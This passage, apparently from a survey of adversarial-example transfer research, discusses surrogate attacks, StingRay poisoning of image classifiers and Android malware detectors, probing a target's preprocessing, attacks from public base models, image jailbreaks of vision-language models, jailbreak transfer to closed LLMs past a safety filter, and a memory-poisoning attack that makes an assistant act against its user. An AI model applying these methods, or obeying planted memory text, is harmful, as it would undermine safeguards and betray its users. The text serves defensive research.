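The second and third rows need a correction. Suciu and colleagues write that hiding a frame of three or six pixels around the image removed 32% or 62% of the features. But an MNIST image is 28 pixels wide, so hiding three pixels on each side leaves 22 × 22 = 484 of the 784 pixels, or 62%, and hiding six leaves 16 × 16 = 256, or about 33%. The percentages therefore appear to be the shares that the attacker could still see, which also explains why the attacker did worse in the 32% setting than in the 62% setting.

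Suciu and colleagues conclude that hiding features reduced the attack's success more than anything else. Among attackers who trained their own surrogates, those who saw only some of the features did have the lowest success rates. But the white-box rate of 80% is a misleading baseline, because the white-box attacker didn't have to train a surrogate. The experiment doesn't include an attacker who knows everything except the weights. The closest attacker had 50,000 images, most of them from the target's training set, and succeeded only 19% of the time. Most of the fall from 80% to 7% may therefore come from having to train a surrogate.

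The last row of the table supports this. The white-box attacker still succeeded 80% of the time when changes to the outer three pixels had no effect, so the attack didn't need those pixels. An attacker who couldn't see them succeeded only 7% of the time, even though they are nearly always blank in MNIST. Having a different network can explain that low rate much better than losing the information in a blank border, which can hardly explain it. JSMA also stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, which tends to hurt transfer.

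The attackers also could not tell how many of their attacks failed on the target. The attacker with the shallower network believed that 99 of his 100 attacks had worked, but only 10 worked on the target. His perceived success rate was higher than the white-box attacker's because his smaller network was easier to fool.

In the settings with limited leverage, perceived success stayed at 80% because the attacker computed his changes as usual and the system then discarded those near the edge. An attacker who knew about the restriction could have changed only the central region. The 4% rate is therefore due both to the restriction and to the attacker not knowing about it.

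### Why the results differ from those of 2016

These rates are far below those of the 2016 substitute attacks, which fooled MetaMind's digit classifier up to 84% of the time. Papernot and colleagues also described the effect of the substitute's architecture as limited, but in Suciu and colleagues' tests a narrower surrogate did twice as well as a shallower one. Suciu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the training data. The 2016 attacker trained the substitute on the target's outputs, so it copied the target closely, while Suciu and colleagues' attacker had only ordinary training images.

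This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The 2016 attacks were also untargeted and changed every pixel by a large amount, while JSMA had to produce one particular digit and changed only some pixels. Either difference could account for much of the gap. Isolating the surrogate's effect would require running the same attack from both kinds of surrogate.

### StingRay on images and Android malware

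Suciu and colleagues also designed StingRay, a poisoning attack that makes the target misclassify one chosen input. The attacker can't change that input, and he can't choose the labels of the training examples he contributes. He proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a training example that already has the label he wants and resembles the chosen input.
2. Change some of its features to make it resemble the chosen input more, but not so much that whoever labels the data would label it differently.
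3. Discard it if it would noticeably harm the surrogate's accuracy on other inputs. (Suciu and colleagues left this step out of the tests described here.)
4. Add the example to the training set, retrain the surrogate, and repeat until the surrogate misclassifies the chosen input or he reaches his limit.

The image attacks poisoned a CIFAR-10 network with 78% accuracy. The attacker measured resemblance by the outputs of the network's third hidden layer, and could add up to 64 images for each of 100 chosen inputs. The malware attacks poisoned a linear SVM trained on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. The attacker wanted the detector to accept a malicious app, so he copied about ten of that app's features into each harmless app he contributed. He could contribute up to 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set. Each setting included 1,717 malware attacks.

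In the table, an attack counts as an actual success only if it worked on both the surrogate and the target, since a sensible attacker wouldn't launch one that had failed on his surrogate. The percentages are shares of all attempts.

| Attacker's limitation | Images: perceived | Images: actual | Malware: perceived | Malware: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 39% of the features (images) or 20% (malware) | 87% | 63% | 79% | 3% |
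| Knows 66% of the features (images) or 60% (malware) | 84% | 71% | 77% | 12% |
| Shallower network (images) or another linear model (malware) | 83% | 65% | 42% | 33% |
| Narrower network (images) or other SVM settings (malware) | 75% | 67% | 38% | 35% |
| Has 70% of the training set (images) or 10% (malware) | 73% | 68% | 69% | 27% |

In the poisoning attack on images, none of the attacker's limitations made much difference. Even with full knowledge, randomness in retraining produced a gap of eight percentage points between perceived and actual success, and most differences between settings were no larger. The same kinds of limitation had ruined the evasion attack on digits. This may be partly because a poisoning attacker changes the target's training, so he doesn't have to find a weakness that the target's existing weights share with his surrogate. But the two experiments used different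 attacks, datasets and networks, so we can't tell from them whether this explanation is right.

Missing features limited attacks on malware detectors more than anything else. An attacker who knew 60% of the features succeeded about a quarter as often as one who knew them all, and did worse than one who had only a tenth of the training apps. Suciu and colleagues explain that a detector trained on only some of the features approximates the real one very poorly. Attacks on images may suffer less because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so an attacker can infer much of the hidden part of a photograph from the visible part. It may be harder to infer which web addresses an app contains from its permission to read contacts.

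The attackers with missing features were also the most confident, believing that 77% or 79% of their attacks had worked, compared with 50% for the attacker who knew everything. The surrogate can't use a hidden feature as evidence that an app is malicious, which may make the surrogate easier to evade.

Demontis and colleagues' attacks on DREBIN detectors don't show this weakness because their attackers always knew the feature set.

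Being unable to change some features hurt the attacker less than not knowing about them. In another malware setting, the attacker knew everything but could change only the roughly 40% of features that come from an app's manifest, a file that lists its permissions and components. He succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 12% for the attacker who knew 60% of the features. The comparison is rough, because manifest features may be more or less useful than average, but it fits the earlier argument that hiding a feature from an attacker harms him more than preventing him from changing it. On images, restricting the changes to 75% of the pixels raised success slightly, to 78%.

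Changing manifest features is also practical. Suciu and colleagues built real apps with the extra entries and submitted them to VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus products. Of 11,847 modified apps whose originals it rated harmless, 10,536 still passed.

In two further applications, the main obstacle was the attacker's limited leverage over the features. Attacks on the predictor of software exploits succeeded only 6% of the time even with full knowledge, because the attacker could post tweets but couldn't edit the vulnerability databases. Attacks on a system that predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario, but only 5% when the attacker could influence fewer features.

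### When the target resizes or compresses an image

An attacker may know that an image classifier takes pixels as input but not know how the system changes the image first. A photograph from a phone may be 1,024 pixels wide or more, while many classifiers take images 224 pixels wide. The system therefore shrinks, crops or compresses the photograph, and the classifier never receives the file that the attacker sent.

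If shrinking is a matrix M, a perturbation δ reaches the classifier as Mδ. The gain from earlier then becomes

gain ≈ (Mδ) · g = δ · (Mᵀg)

The attacker therefore needs to follow Mᵀg, which requires both M and a good estimate of g. The simplest way to shrink an image is to keep one pixel from each block and discard the rest, so changing a discarded pixel has no effect.

*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measured how much knowledge of the preprocessing helps attackers who query the target and see only its labels. The target was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The attacks kept searching for an adversarial example closer to the original image, so a poorly suited attack produced a larger perturbation rather than failing outright. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation for untargeted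 attacks with one search method, HopSkipJump. Smaller values are better for the attacker.

| Preprocessing | Attacker ignores it | Attacker takes it into account |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping one pixel per block | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, with bilinear interpolation | 25.5 | 6.0 |
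| Rounding to 4 bits per colour value | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

For the first two kinds of preprocessing, not knowing about the step lengthens the attacker's perturbation by about the factor expected from geometry. Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels removes a border, so an attacker who spreads his changes evenly over the whole image makes a perturbation 256/224 = 1.14 times as long as necessary. Attacks made without knowledge of the cropping needed perturbations 8% to 16% longer. For shrinking, the expected ratio is 1,024/224 = 4.6, and the measured ratio was 4.5.

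An attacker who knows how the target shrinks images can avoid the waste. He first runs the attack on an image that already has the right size, x_m, and gets an adversarial version, x′_m. He then computes the smallest change to the full-size image x that shrinks to exactly that result:

x′ = x + M⁺(x′_m − x_m)

M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, gives the shortest of the many perturbations that would work. This method doesn't suit rounding or JPEG compression, where the classifier can receive only certain values. For these, Sitawarin and colleagues apply the preprocessing to each query before sending it, which steers the search towards changes that survive preprocessing. An attacker who knew about JPEG compression even needed a smaller perturbation than with no compression, presumably because rounding can turn a tiny change into a full step.

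Knowing the preprocessing mattered more than having a good attack. In targeted attacks with the simplest kind of shrinking, the weakest of four search methods needed a perturbation of 46.3 when it took the shrinking into account, while the strongest needed 90.5 when it didn't. More queries didn't remove this difference, since the perturbations stopped getting much smaller after about 10,000 queries. The advantage was smaller for some combinations of preprocessing steps. For example, when the target model shrank the input, cropped it and then rounded it to 8 bits, a targeted attack needed 97.9 with knowledge of these steps and 122.4 without it.

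### Finding out the preprocessing

An attacker with query access can work out the preprocessing by guessing and checking. Sitawarin and colleagues' method starts with two images that differ by 1/255 in a single pixel but get different labels. Finding such a pair takes about 40 queries. Both images lie so close to the boundary between two classes that almost any further change will flip one of the labels.

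The attacker then guesses, for example, that the target shrinks images to 224 pixels with bilinear interpolation. He alters both images in a way that this operation would completely undo. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before, so both labels stay the same. If the guess is wrong, at least one label will probably change. He repeats the test until chance is unlikely to explain the result.

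Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet classifiers hosted on Hugging Face, where they could check the answers. Each experiment used ten models.

| What the attacker has to find | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Any output size from 200 to 800 pixels, and the shrinking method | 632 |
| Size and method, from a short list of common ones | 49 |
| Amount of cropping | 52 |
| JPEG quality, from 50 to 100 | 70 |

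A list of common settings cut the number of queries needed to find the size by more than 90%, so general knowledge of how developers build image classifiers can replace most of the queries. The attacker has to find the size only once, however many images he then alters. But the method works only if the real preprocessing is among his guesses.

A zero-query attacker can't check his guesses, so he has to rely on common settings or on perturbations that survive many kinds of preprocessing. Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test transfer from a surrogate, so their figures can't be converted into transfer rates. Suciu and colleagues' digit experiment is closer to this attacker's situation, because the system discarded some of the attacker's changes without his knowledge. Although he had the target's exact weights, his success rate fell from 80% to 34% when only changes in the central 41% of the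 image counted.

### Network traffic with known features

An attacker may also know all the features but control only some. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, studied this case on five public collections of network traffic from 1999 to 2022. Each example is a connection between two computers, described by 25 to 83 features. The sender directly controls some features, such as the number of packets sent, and can influence others only indirectly, such as the rate of connections over time. The rest, such as the number of bytes that come back, depend on the other computer or the network. Li allowed the attacker to change only the features that the sender directly controls.

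The attacker trained a surrogate on the benchmark's training data and never queried the targets. The surrogate was XGBoost, which sums the outputs of many decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The conventional targets were LightGBM, which works in much the same way, and a small neural network. The other targets were seven language models, which received the features as a short text and were asked to name the type of traffic.

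Trees have no usable gradient, so Li's main attack estimated one by raising each feature by 0.001 of its range and recording the change in the surrogate's loss. A second attack, NES, moved all the controllable features at once in random directions and combined the results. The table shows how often each attack changed a correct answer to a wrong one, averaged over budgets from 1% to 50% of each feature's range. The language-model figures for NES are averages of the rates Li reports for each model.

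| Dataset | Features under direct control | Language models, main attack | LightGBM, main attack | Language models, NES | LightGBM, NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 20 of 41 | 29% | 32% | 30% | 40% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 15 of 41 | 29% | 33% | 34% | 51% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 of 25 | 69% | 48% | 67% | 63% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 54% | 8% | 54% | 21% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 31% | 44% | 31% | 60% |

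Li concludes from the main attack that the language models were more vulnerable than LightGBM on two datasets, about equally vulnerable on two and less vulnerable on one. With NES, they were clearly more vulnerable only on RT-IoT2022. A step of 0.001 is often too small to reach the nearest threshold in a tree, so the main attack may have missed weaknesses that the two tree-based models shared. The small neural network resisted best, with error rates of 1% to 22% under the main attack, but Li attributes this to poor transfer from trees rather than real robustness.

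A third attack repeatedly changed whichever single feature raised the surrogate's loss most. It fooled the language models on RT-IoT2022 only 0.5% of the time. Li's explanation is that the best single feature to change depends on the details of one model, while changes spread over many features are less specific to it. Among the conventional targets, the single-feature attack beat the main one only against LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018. LightGBM and the surrogate gave the same answer 98% of the time on that dataset, so they largely shared the details the attack relied on.

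In eight tests against language models, an attacker who had the features and the training data gained little from choosing a particular surrogate algorithm. The average success rates were 50.1% with XGBoost, 49.6% with a neural network and 50.5% with logistic regression.

This may be partly because the language models were sensitive to almost any change. When Li randomly altered the controllable features by up to 15% of their range, one model (LLaMA3-8B) misclassified 45.2% of the RT-IoT2022 connections it had originally classified correctly. Changes guided by the surrogate raised this to 60.7%, so about three quarters of the attack's success required no surrogate. Li also counted any reply that didn't match a label as an error, and let the attack produce impossible values such as fractions of a packet. On NSL-KDD, rounding these to whole numbers reduced the success rate by 22% to 26% at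 the larger budgets, but hardly at all at the smaller ones.

Whether the surrogate helped depended on how the target turned features into text. When the same model received the features as JSON, random changes did as well as those guided by the surrogate on RT-IoT2022 and better on HIKARI-2021. The attacker used the same features, data and surrogate as before, and only the target's preprocessing, which the attacker couldn't see, had changed.

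Rounding reduced the attack's success much more against LightGBM than against language models. When the system rounded each controllable feature to the nearest 5% of its range, the attack's success rate against LightGBM on RT-IoT2022 fell from 14.8% to 5.9% at a budget of 5%. Against a language model on the same data, it fell by less than a tenth. Against another language model on HIKARI-2021, it rose from 39.6% to 45.2%.

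Li's attacker always knew every feature and its range, so the study doesn't measure how much less effective the attack would be if the attacker had to guess them. A real attacker may also have less control over the features than Li assumed. Li treated each feature as independent, but changing the number of bytes sent also changes the average packet size, and Li didn't check that the altered connections would still carry out the original attack.

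## Targets built from public base models

Many developers now download a base model, whose pretrained weights are public, and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) instead of training a model from scratch. They keep the fine-tuned model private, but an attacker can download the same base model and use it as a surrogate. In the earlier notation, the attacker's knowledge is still (D̂, X, f, ŵ), but ŵ is now the set of weights from which the target's fine-tuning started.

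*Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) describes an attacker of image models who has the base model and the images he wants to alter, but not the fine-tuned weights or the details of the fine-tuning. In related work from 2022 and 2023, the attacker lacked the images too, so he had to make one perturbation that would work on all of them. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) adds an attacker, such as the company that published the base model, who also has the data used to pretrain it.

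### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

A base model for images turns an image x into a list of numbers, B(x), called its representation. The developer adds a few new layers that turn the representation into labels. The cheapest way to fine-tune is to freeze the base model and train only the new layers. By the chain rule, the target's input gradient is then

g = J_B(x)ᵀ · v

J_B(x) is the Jacobian (matrix of partial derivatives) of the representation, and v is the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the representation. The attacker can compute J_B(x) exactly from the public file, but not v. The attacker may not need v, because a perturbation that moves the representation far enough will probably change the label whatever the new layers are.

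If the developer trains all the weights, J_B(x) changes too. As a simplified example, suppose the base model and the target do the same task, and fine-tuning adds a vector to the input gradient that is perpendicular to it and r times as long. The cosine between the old and new gradients is then 1/√(1 + r²), which is 0.89 when r = 0.5 and 0.32 when r = 3. Separately trained ImageNet networks had cosines close to zero, so under these assumptions even a heavily fine-tuned target would be easier to attack from its base model than from an unrelated network.

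Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared the two kinds of fine-tuning in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025). They made 352 image classifiers from 21 public base models, varying the dataset, the number of new layers (one or three) and whether training changed all the weights or only those of the new layers. They attacked each classifier using adversarial examples made on others built from the same base model, in about 20,000 pairings.

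Attack success fell most when attackers guessed wrongly whether the developer had frozen the base model. It fell less when they used the wrong dataset, and least when they assumed the wrong number of layers. Attacks on targets with a frozen base succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks. Attacks were much weaker when the developer had trained all the weights, and knowing the other details then hardly helped.

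Arakelyan and colleagues also attacked the base model B alone, with no labels and no new layers. The attacker chooses the perturbation δ to maximise 1 − cos(B(x + δ), B(x)), which turns the representation as far as possible from its original direction. This attack worked better than those built on almost all the fine-tuned surrogates. They conclude that having the base model's weights helps an attacker at least as much as knowing everything about the target except its weights.

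The experiment behind that conclusion compared the attack on the base model with attacks from surrogates that matched the target in everything but batch size (the number of training images per step). These surrogates came from the same base model, so both attackers had its weights. The result therefore shows that details of the fine-tuning add little once an attacker has the base model, but not how much they would help an attacker without it. Arakelyan and colleagues also report that the base-model attack beat the Square Attack, a strong query attack, but they allowed the Square Attack only 10 queries per image, while it needed 2,317 on average in Suya and colleagues' tests.

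### Speech recognition in three languages

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) measured how well adversarial examples transfer from base speech recognition models to fine-tuned ones. They fine-tuned four public models (wav2vec2, MMS-1B and two versions of OpenAI's Whisper), each on about 30 hours of recordings in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The attacker had the base model and altered each recording to raise that model's loss, without querying the fine-tuned model. The perturbation had to be at least 27 decibels quieter than the speech, so no point on the waveform moved by more than about 4.5% of the recording's average (root-mean-square) level.

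The study measures success by word error rate, which is the number of words the model replaces, omits or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. The rate can exceed 100% because a model can add any number of words. The table shows averages over the twelve combinations of model and language.

| Target | Original recordings | Recordings altered on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model itself | 24.5% | 136% |
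| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker, the proposed defence | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Fine-tuning weakened the attack, but the transcripts were still useless. The lowest error rate among the ordinary fine-tuned models was 68.4%, for a Whisper model in Polish. Whisper bases each word partly on the words it has already written, so it can produce fluent text unrelated to the recording. It transcribed a Portuguese sentence about a late train as a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. The other two models tended to break words into fragments.

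Fine-tuning on more data gave little protection against the attack. Nafez and colleagues trained two of the models on 1,000 hours of speech from the Polish parliament. Increasing the data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the error rate under attack by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%. They conclude that the weakness is fundamental and not due to a shortage of data. But they trained for only one pass over the recordings, so longer training might still move the target further from the base model.

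The proposed defence uses the fact that the developer can guess which surrogate an attacker will choose. In the earlier formula, the attacker gains ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ. Standard adversarial fine-tuning tries to shrink ‖g‖, the target's sensitivity to perturbations in general. If the developer instead trains the target on perturbations made on the base model, he only has to lower cos θ, its sensitivity in the directions that attacker will use. TransferBreaker minimises

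ℓ(f_t(x), y) + λ₁ · ℓ(f_t(x + δ), y) + (λ₂/d) · ‖h_t(x + δ) − h_b(x)‖²

Here f_t is the target, and the first two terms are its losses on the original and altered recordings. The third term keeps the target's internal representation of the altered recording, h_t, close to the base model's internal representation of the original, h_b. Each representation is a list of d numbers. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are 4 and 2.5.

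Half the perturbations used in training come from the base model alone. For the other half, the program starts with the base model's gradient and gradually mixes in the target's, until both count equally. A simpler version, which used only perturbations from the base model, held the Polish Whisper-Medium model's error rate to 22.4% against the attack on the base model, but an attacker who trained a surrogate with the same defence raised it to 57.6%. The full method reduced the error rate under this second attack to 44.1%, while the rate under the first rose slightly to 24.2%. One pass through the training data took 5.2 hours, compared with 0.42 hours for ordinary fine-tuning.

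### A surrogate that differs only in its random seed

Nafez and colleagues then gave attackers increasing knowledge of targets defended by TransferBreaker. The table shows word error rates for two of the base models in two languages. Higher rates are better for the attacker.

| What the attacker has | Polish, Whisper-Medium | Polish, wav2vec2 | Portuguese, Whisper-Medium | Portuguese, wav2vec2 | Average |
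|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% | 17.0% |
| Base model only | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% | 25.9% |
| Base model, defence procedure and other speech data | 44.1% | 40.7% | 44.7% | 48.9% | 44.6% |
| Base model, defence procedure and the target's own training data | 48.6% | 45.2% | 49.1% | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| The target's weights | 57.5% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 61.0% | 57.8% |

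The attacker with the target's own training data lacked its weights, so he trained a surrogate from the same base model with the same settings. Only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training, was different. He still fell 7.6 to 9.3 points short of the white-box attacker. Nafez and colleagues explain that the two training runs diverge, so the models share only some of their weak points.

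This comparison isolates the effect of knowing the target's final weights better than most earlier experiments, in which the surrogates usually also differed from the target in their starting weights or training data. Without them, the attacker still caused nearly four fifths of the extra errors that the white-box attacker did, using only one surrogate. Crafting the examples on an ensemble of surrogates, each trained from a different seed, would probably narrow the gap.

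Knowing the defence procedure helped attackers most. It roughly tripled the number of extra errors, even though the surrogate was trained on audiobooks and the target on recordings of volunteers reading prompts. Replacing the audiobooks with the target's training data added only 4.5 points.

These steps are specific to a defended target. The base-model attack did badly because the developer had trained the target against that attack. On ordinary fine-tuned versions of the same four models, it produced an average error rate of 91.6%, far more than the white-box attack achieved on the defended versions. An attacker facing an ordinary fine-tuned model may therefore need little beyond the base model. Against the attacker who trained a surrogate on audiobooks, TransferBreaker was only slightly better than standard adversarial fine-tuning, with an average error rate of 43.1% compared with 45.0%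 across three of the base models. The much-improved figure of 27.8% applies to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence or doesn't adapt to it.

### Sharing one component of a system

A private system can also contain some public parts unchanged. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested systems made of several parts and varied one part at a time. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared attacks on ImageNet models.)

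One experiment compared systems that had the same ordinary ResNet-50 classifier but different purifiers, which are programs that try to remove perturbations from an image before it is classified. Simple purifiers blur or compress the image. Diffusion purifiers add noise and then remove it with an image-generating model. The attacker had the classifier's weights and could change each pixel by up to 4/255. He ran an iterated attack either through the classifier alone or through a purifier of his own followed by the classifier. The table shows how often each target misclassified the altered images.

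| Target's purifier | Attack without a purifier | Attack through a mean filter | Attack through DDIM, a fast diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | same purifier | 94.2% |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8% | 100.0% | 96.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 35.8% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 6.0% | 7.4% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion (diffusion) | 24.8% | 44.4% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 8.8% | 58.0% |
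| DCDefense (diffusion) | 6.0% | 9.8% | 69.6% |
| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 13.2% | 91.2% |

Having the exact classifier helped an attacker little without a suitable purifier. An attacker with DDIM succeeded against every purifier tested, including the filters and JPEG compression. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak purifier lets many kinds of perturbation through, so an attack made on it may rely on perturbations that a stronger purifier removes. A perturbation that survives a strong purifier usually survives a weak one too.

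They report an average success rate of 80.4% with DDIM, but that includes a classifier with no purifier, and the average for the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. They conclude that breaking one such defence exposes the rest of its family. The evidence supports this for an attacker who knows the classifier. If the classifier were private too, the attacker would also have to overcome the differences between classifiers, which were large at a budget of 4/255. The best attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged only 14.3% across three ImageNet classifiers of other designs.

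Another experiment varied the vision encoder of a question-answering system, the part that turns an image into numbers for a language model. The language model and the network connecting it to the encoder stayed the same. One encoder was CLIP's, and the other three (FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP) were versions of it fine-tuned to resist perturbations. The table shows how often untargeted perturbations of up to 4/255 produced a wrong answer.

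| Perturbation made on | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 35.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | 13.8% | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | 13.8% | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | 12.8% |

The top row also shows transfer from a base model to fine-tuned ones, but the result is almost the opposite of that for speech recognition. One reason is that the robust encoders were hard to fool even when the attacker had their weights. They also shared weaknesses with one another that they no longer shared with CLIP. Attacks between FARE and SimCLIP were about nine tenths as successful as white-box attacks, and attacks to or from TeCoA were about half as successful. An attacker who knows that a developer has used a robust version of CLIP would do better to craft adversarial examples on another robust version than on the original.

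Sharing an architecture did little to help perturbations transfer when only the target had been adversarially trained. Perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 with the standard iterated attack fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time.

### Perturbed images and vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, usually combine a vision encoder with a language model. Many developers use the same public encoders and language models, so one might expect perturbed images to transfer easily between these systems.

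Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found little or no transfer of image jailbreaks, which are images that make a model answer harmful requests. They tested more than 40 models with public weights. An image optimized on one model always worked on that model, and for many different requests, but had little or no effect on any other, even when the two models shared a vision encoder or language model. Optimizing the image on eight models at once didn't help it transfer to others.

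Transfer appeared only between nearly identical models. Schaeffer and colleagues built four models with the same encoder, language model and random starting weights for the connecting network, but gave three of them extra training data. Another AI model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the answers were. An image made to attack the first model raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the first model.

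Further training weakened the attack. An image made using a model after one pass through its training data produced a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% without an attack. The attack failed completely on a model that started from the same parts but had its connecting network trained first and its language model afterwards, instead of both together. When the researchers attacked eight near-copies of a target at once, scores came close to the maximum on every target except the one trained in two stages.

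Later studies had more success with a different goal, making a model describe one image as though it were another. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models without knowing their architecture, weights or training data. They altered a photograph by up to 16/255 per pixel so that five public models represented it more like a chosen second image. GPT-4o then rated how similar the target's descriptions of the two images were, from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as success because it meant that the descriptions had the same main subject.

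Two other studies of the same kind of attack also report results for stricter thresholds: *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), which used the same five surrogates, and *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), the attacker altered both an image and its caption to make the target misjudge whether they matched. The table lists these results alongside the negative ones.

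| What the attacker had | Goal | Targets | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or eight open vision-language models | Answers to harmful requests | Other open models | Little or none |
| Eight near-copies of the target | Answers to harmful requests | Near-copies with public weights | Near the maximum score, with one exception |
| One open image-and-text model, ALBEF | Wrong judgement of whether image and caption match | Three open models | 50.3% to 91.1% |
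| Five public models | Description with the chosen main subject (score of 0.5) | Five closed models from 2026 | 55.7% to 81.2% |
| The same five public models | Closer description (score of 0.8) | Six closed models | 17.7% to 54.3% |
| Public models | Nearly the same description (score of 0.9) | Six closed models | 3.3% to 12.1% |

The positive results depend heavily on what counts as success. An attacker can often make a model report a dog where there is a cat, but can rarely control the whole description. Part of the fall between the last three rows may come from differences in the attacks and targets, but the threshold also matters within a single attack. M-Attack, an older method, succeeded on GPT-4o 22.4% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 and 6.4% at 0.9. Versions of the closed models that reason before answering were no safer overall. At 0.9, the best attack's success rate was slightly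 lower on the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 and slightly higher on those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Success rates also varied widely with the method, even among attackers with the same knowledge. Jia and colleagues compared attacks on six closed models, using the same five surrogates, budget and number of steps for each attack. Average success rates ranged from 0.1% to 75.0%, and their own attack had the highest. However, they chose some of its settings by testing it on those six models, so it benefited from queries to the targets. On the five newer models in the table, which they didn't use for tuning, its average was 66.7%. Some of this drop was probably because the newer models were harder to fool, since the best earlier method also fell from 58.9% to 45.2%.

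The caption results are harder to interpret because LLaVA-Mistral-7B may have often given the wrong answer even without an attack. Three earlier attacks all succeeded about 90% of the time on this model, while their success on the other two models varied more.

The positive and negative results are compatible because the attackers had different goals. An attacker who wants to change a model's description of an image has to make the encoder represent the image as something else, and encoders trained on similar images may represent a dog in similar ways. Getting an answer to a harmful request requires influencing the language model's behavior through internal values whose effect depends on how that particular model connects its parts. This would fit the finding in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that perturbations to a network's internal layers transfer poorly. But the studies also differed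 in their surrogates and methods, and Schaeffer and colleagues needed one image to work for many requests, so a fair test would change only the attacker's goal.

### Transfer between language models

Text perturbations have transferred better than images made to get harmful answers. Zou and colleagues used open models to make text that got harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this result but note that Meade and colleagues later questioned how well such text transfers.

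Newer closed models resist these attacks better. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports attempts to get closed models to answer harmful requests without access to their weights. The best method succeeded 46.67% of the time on GPT-4.1 but only 18.67% on GPT-5. Seven earlier methods, the best of which reached 43.33% on GPT-4.1, all scored 0% on GPT-5. In many cases GPT-5 began to give a harmful answer, but a separate filter blocked it. The GPT-5 figures therefore measure transfer to the whole service, and the model alone may be easier to fool.

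A related model from the same developer can be a good surrogate or a useless one. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) studies an attack that plants text in an AI assistant's long-term memory so that the assistant will act against its user in a later session. The researchers optimised the text on GPT-5-mini and tested it unchanged on GPT-5, using several ways of storing memories and no defence.

| How the assistant stores memories | Success on GPT-5-mini | Success on GPT-5 |
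|---|---|---|
| Retrieves relevant passages from past sessions | 80% | 70% |
| Keeps past sessions in the model's input | 60% | 35% |
| Saves memories through explicit commands | 15% | 5% |
| Uses Mem0, a separate memory program | 85% | 0% |

The attack that worked best on GPT-5-mini failed completely on GPT-5. The researchers suggest that Mem0 and the explicit commands require more precisely formatted text, which the attacker has to adjust for each model. The attacker's success on the smaller model therefore did not predict success on the larger one, even though he knew which memory system the target used.

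## Whether keeping a model secret protects it

Researchers disagree about how much protection a developer gains by keeping a model's weights private.

One position is that secrecy offers a model little protection, because an attacker can use a surrogate instead. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google without knowing their weights or learning algorithms. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues also point out in *PubDef* (2023) that attackers can reverse-engineer a model shipped to users and recover its weights. On this view, a developer should test every defence against an attacker who knows everything, since a model that withstands that attacker should withstand anyone who knows less.

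The opposing position is that real attackers know little and often fail. Fenaux and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because companies guard their weights, and think that limits on queries can stop most query attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues add that preparing for an all-knowing attacker makes a model less accurate, even when no one attacks. The best adversarially trained ImageNet model in their comparison classified 63.0% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 80.4% for an undefended model. Neither team thinks that secrecy alone is enough.

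The disagreement is therefore about how much worse attackers do without the weights, and whether the lower odds put them off.

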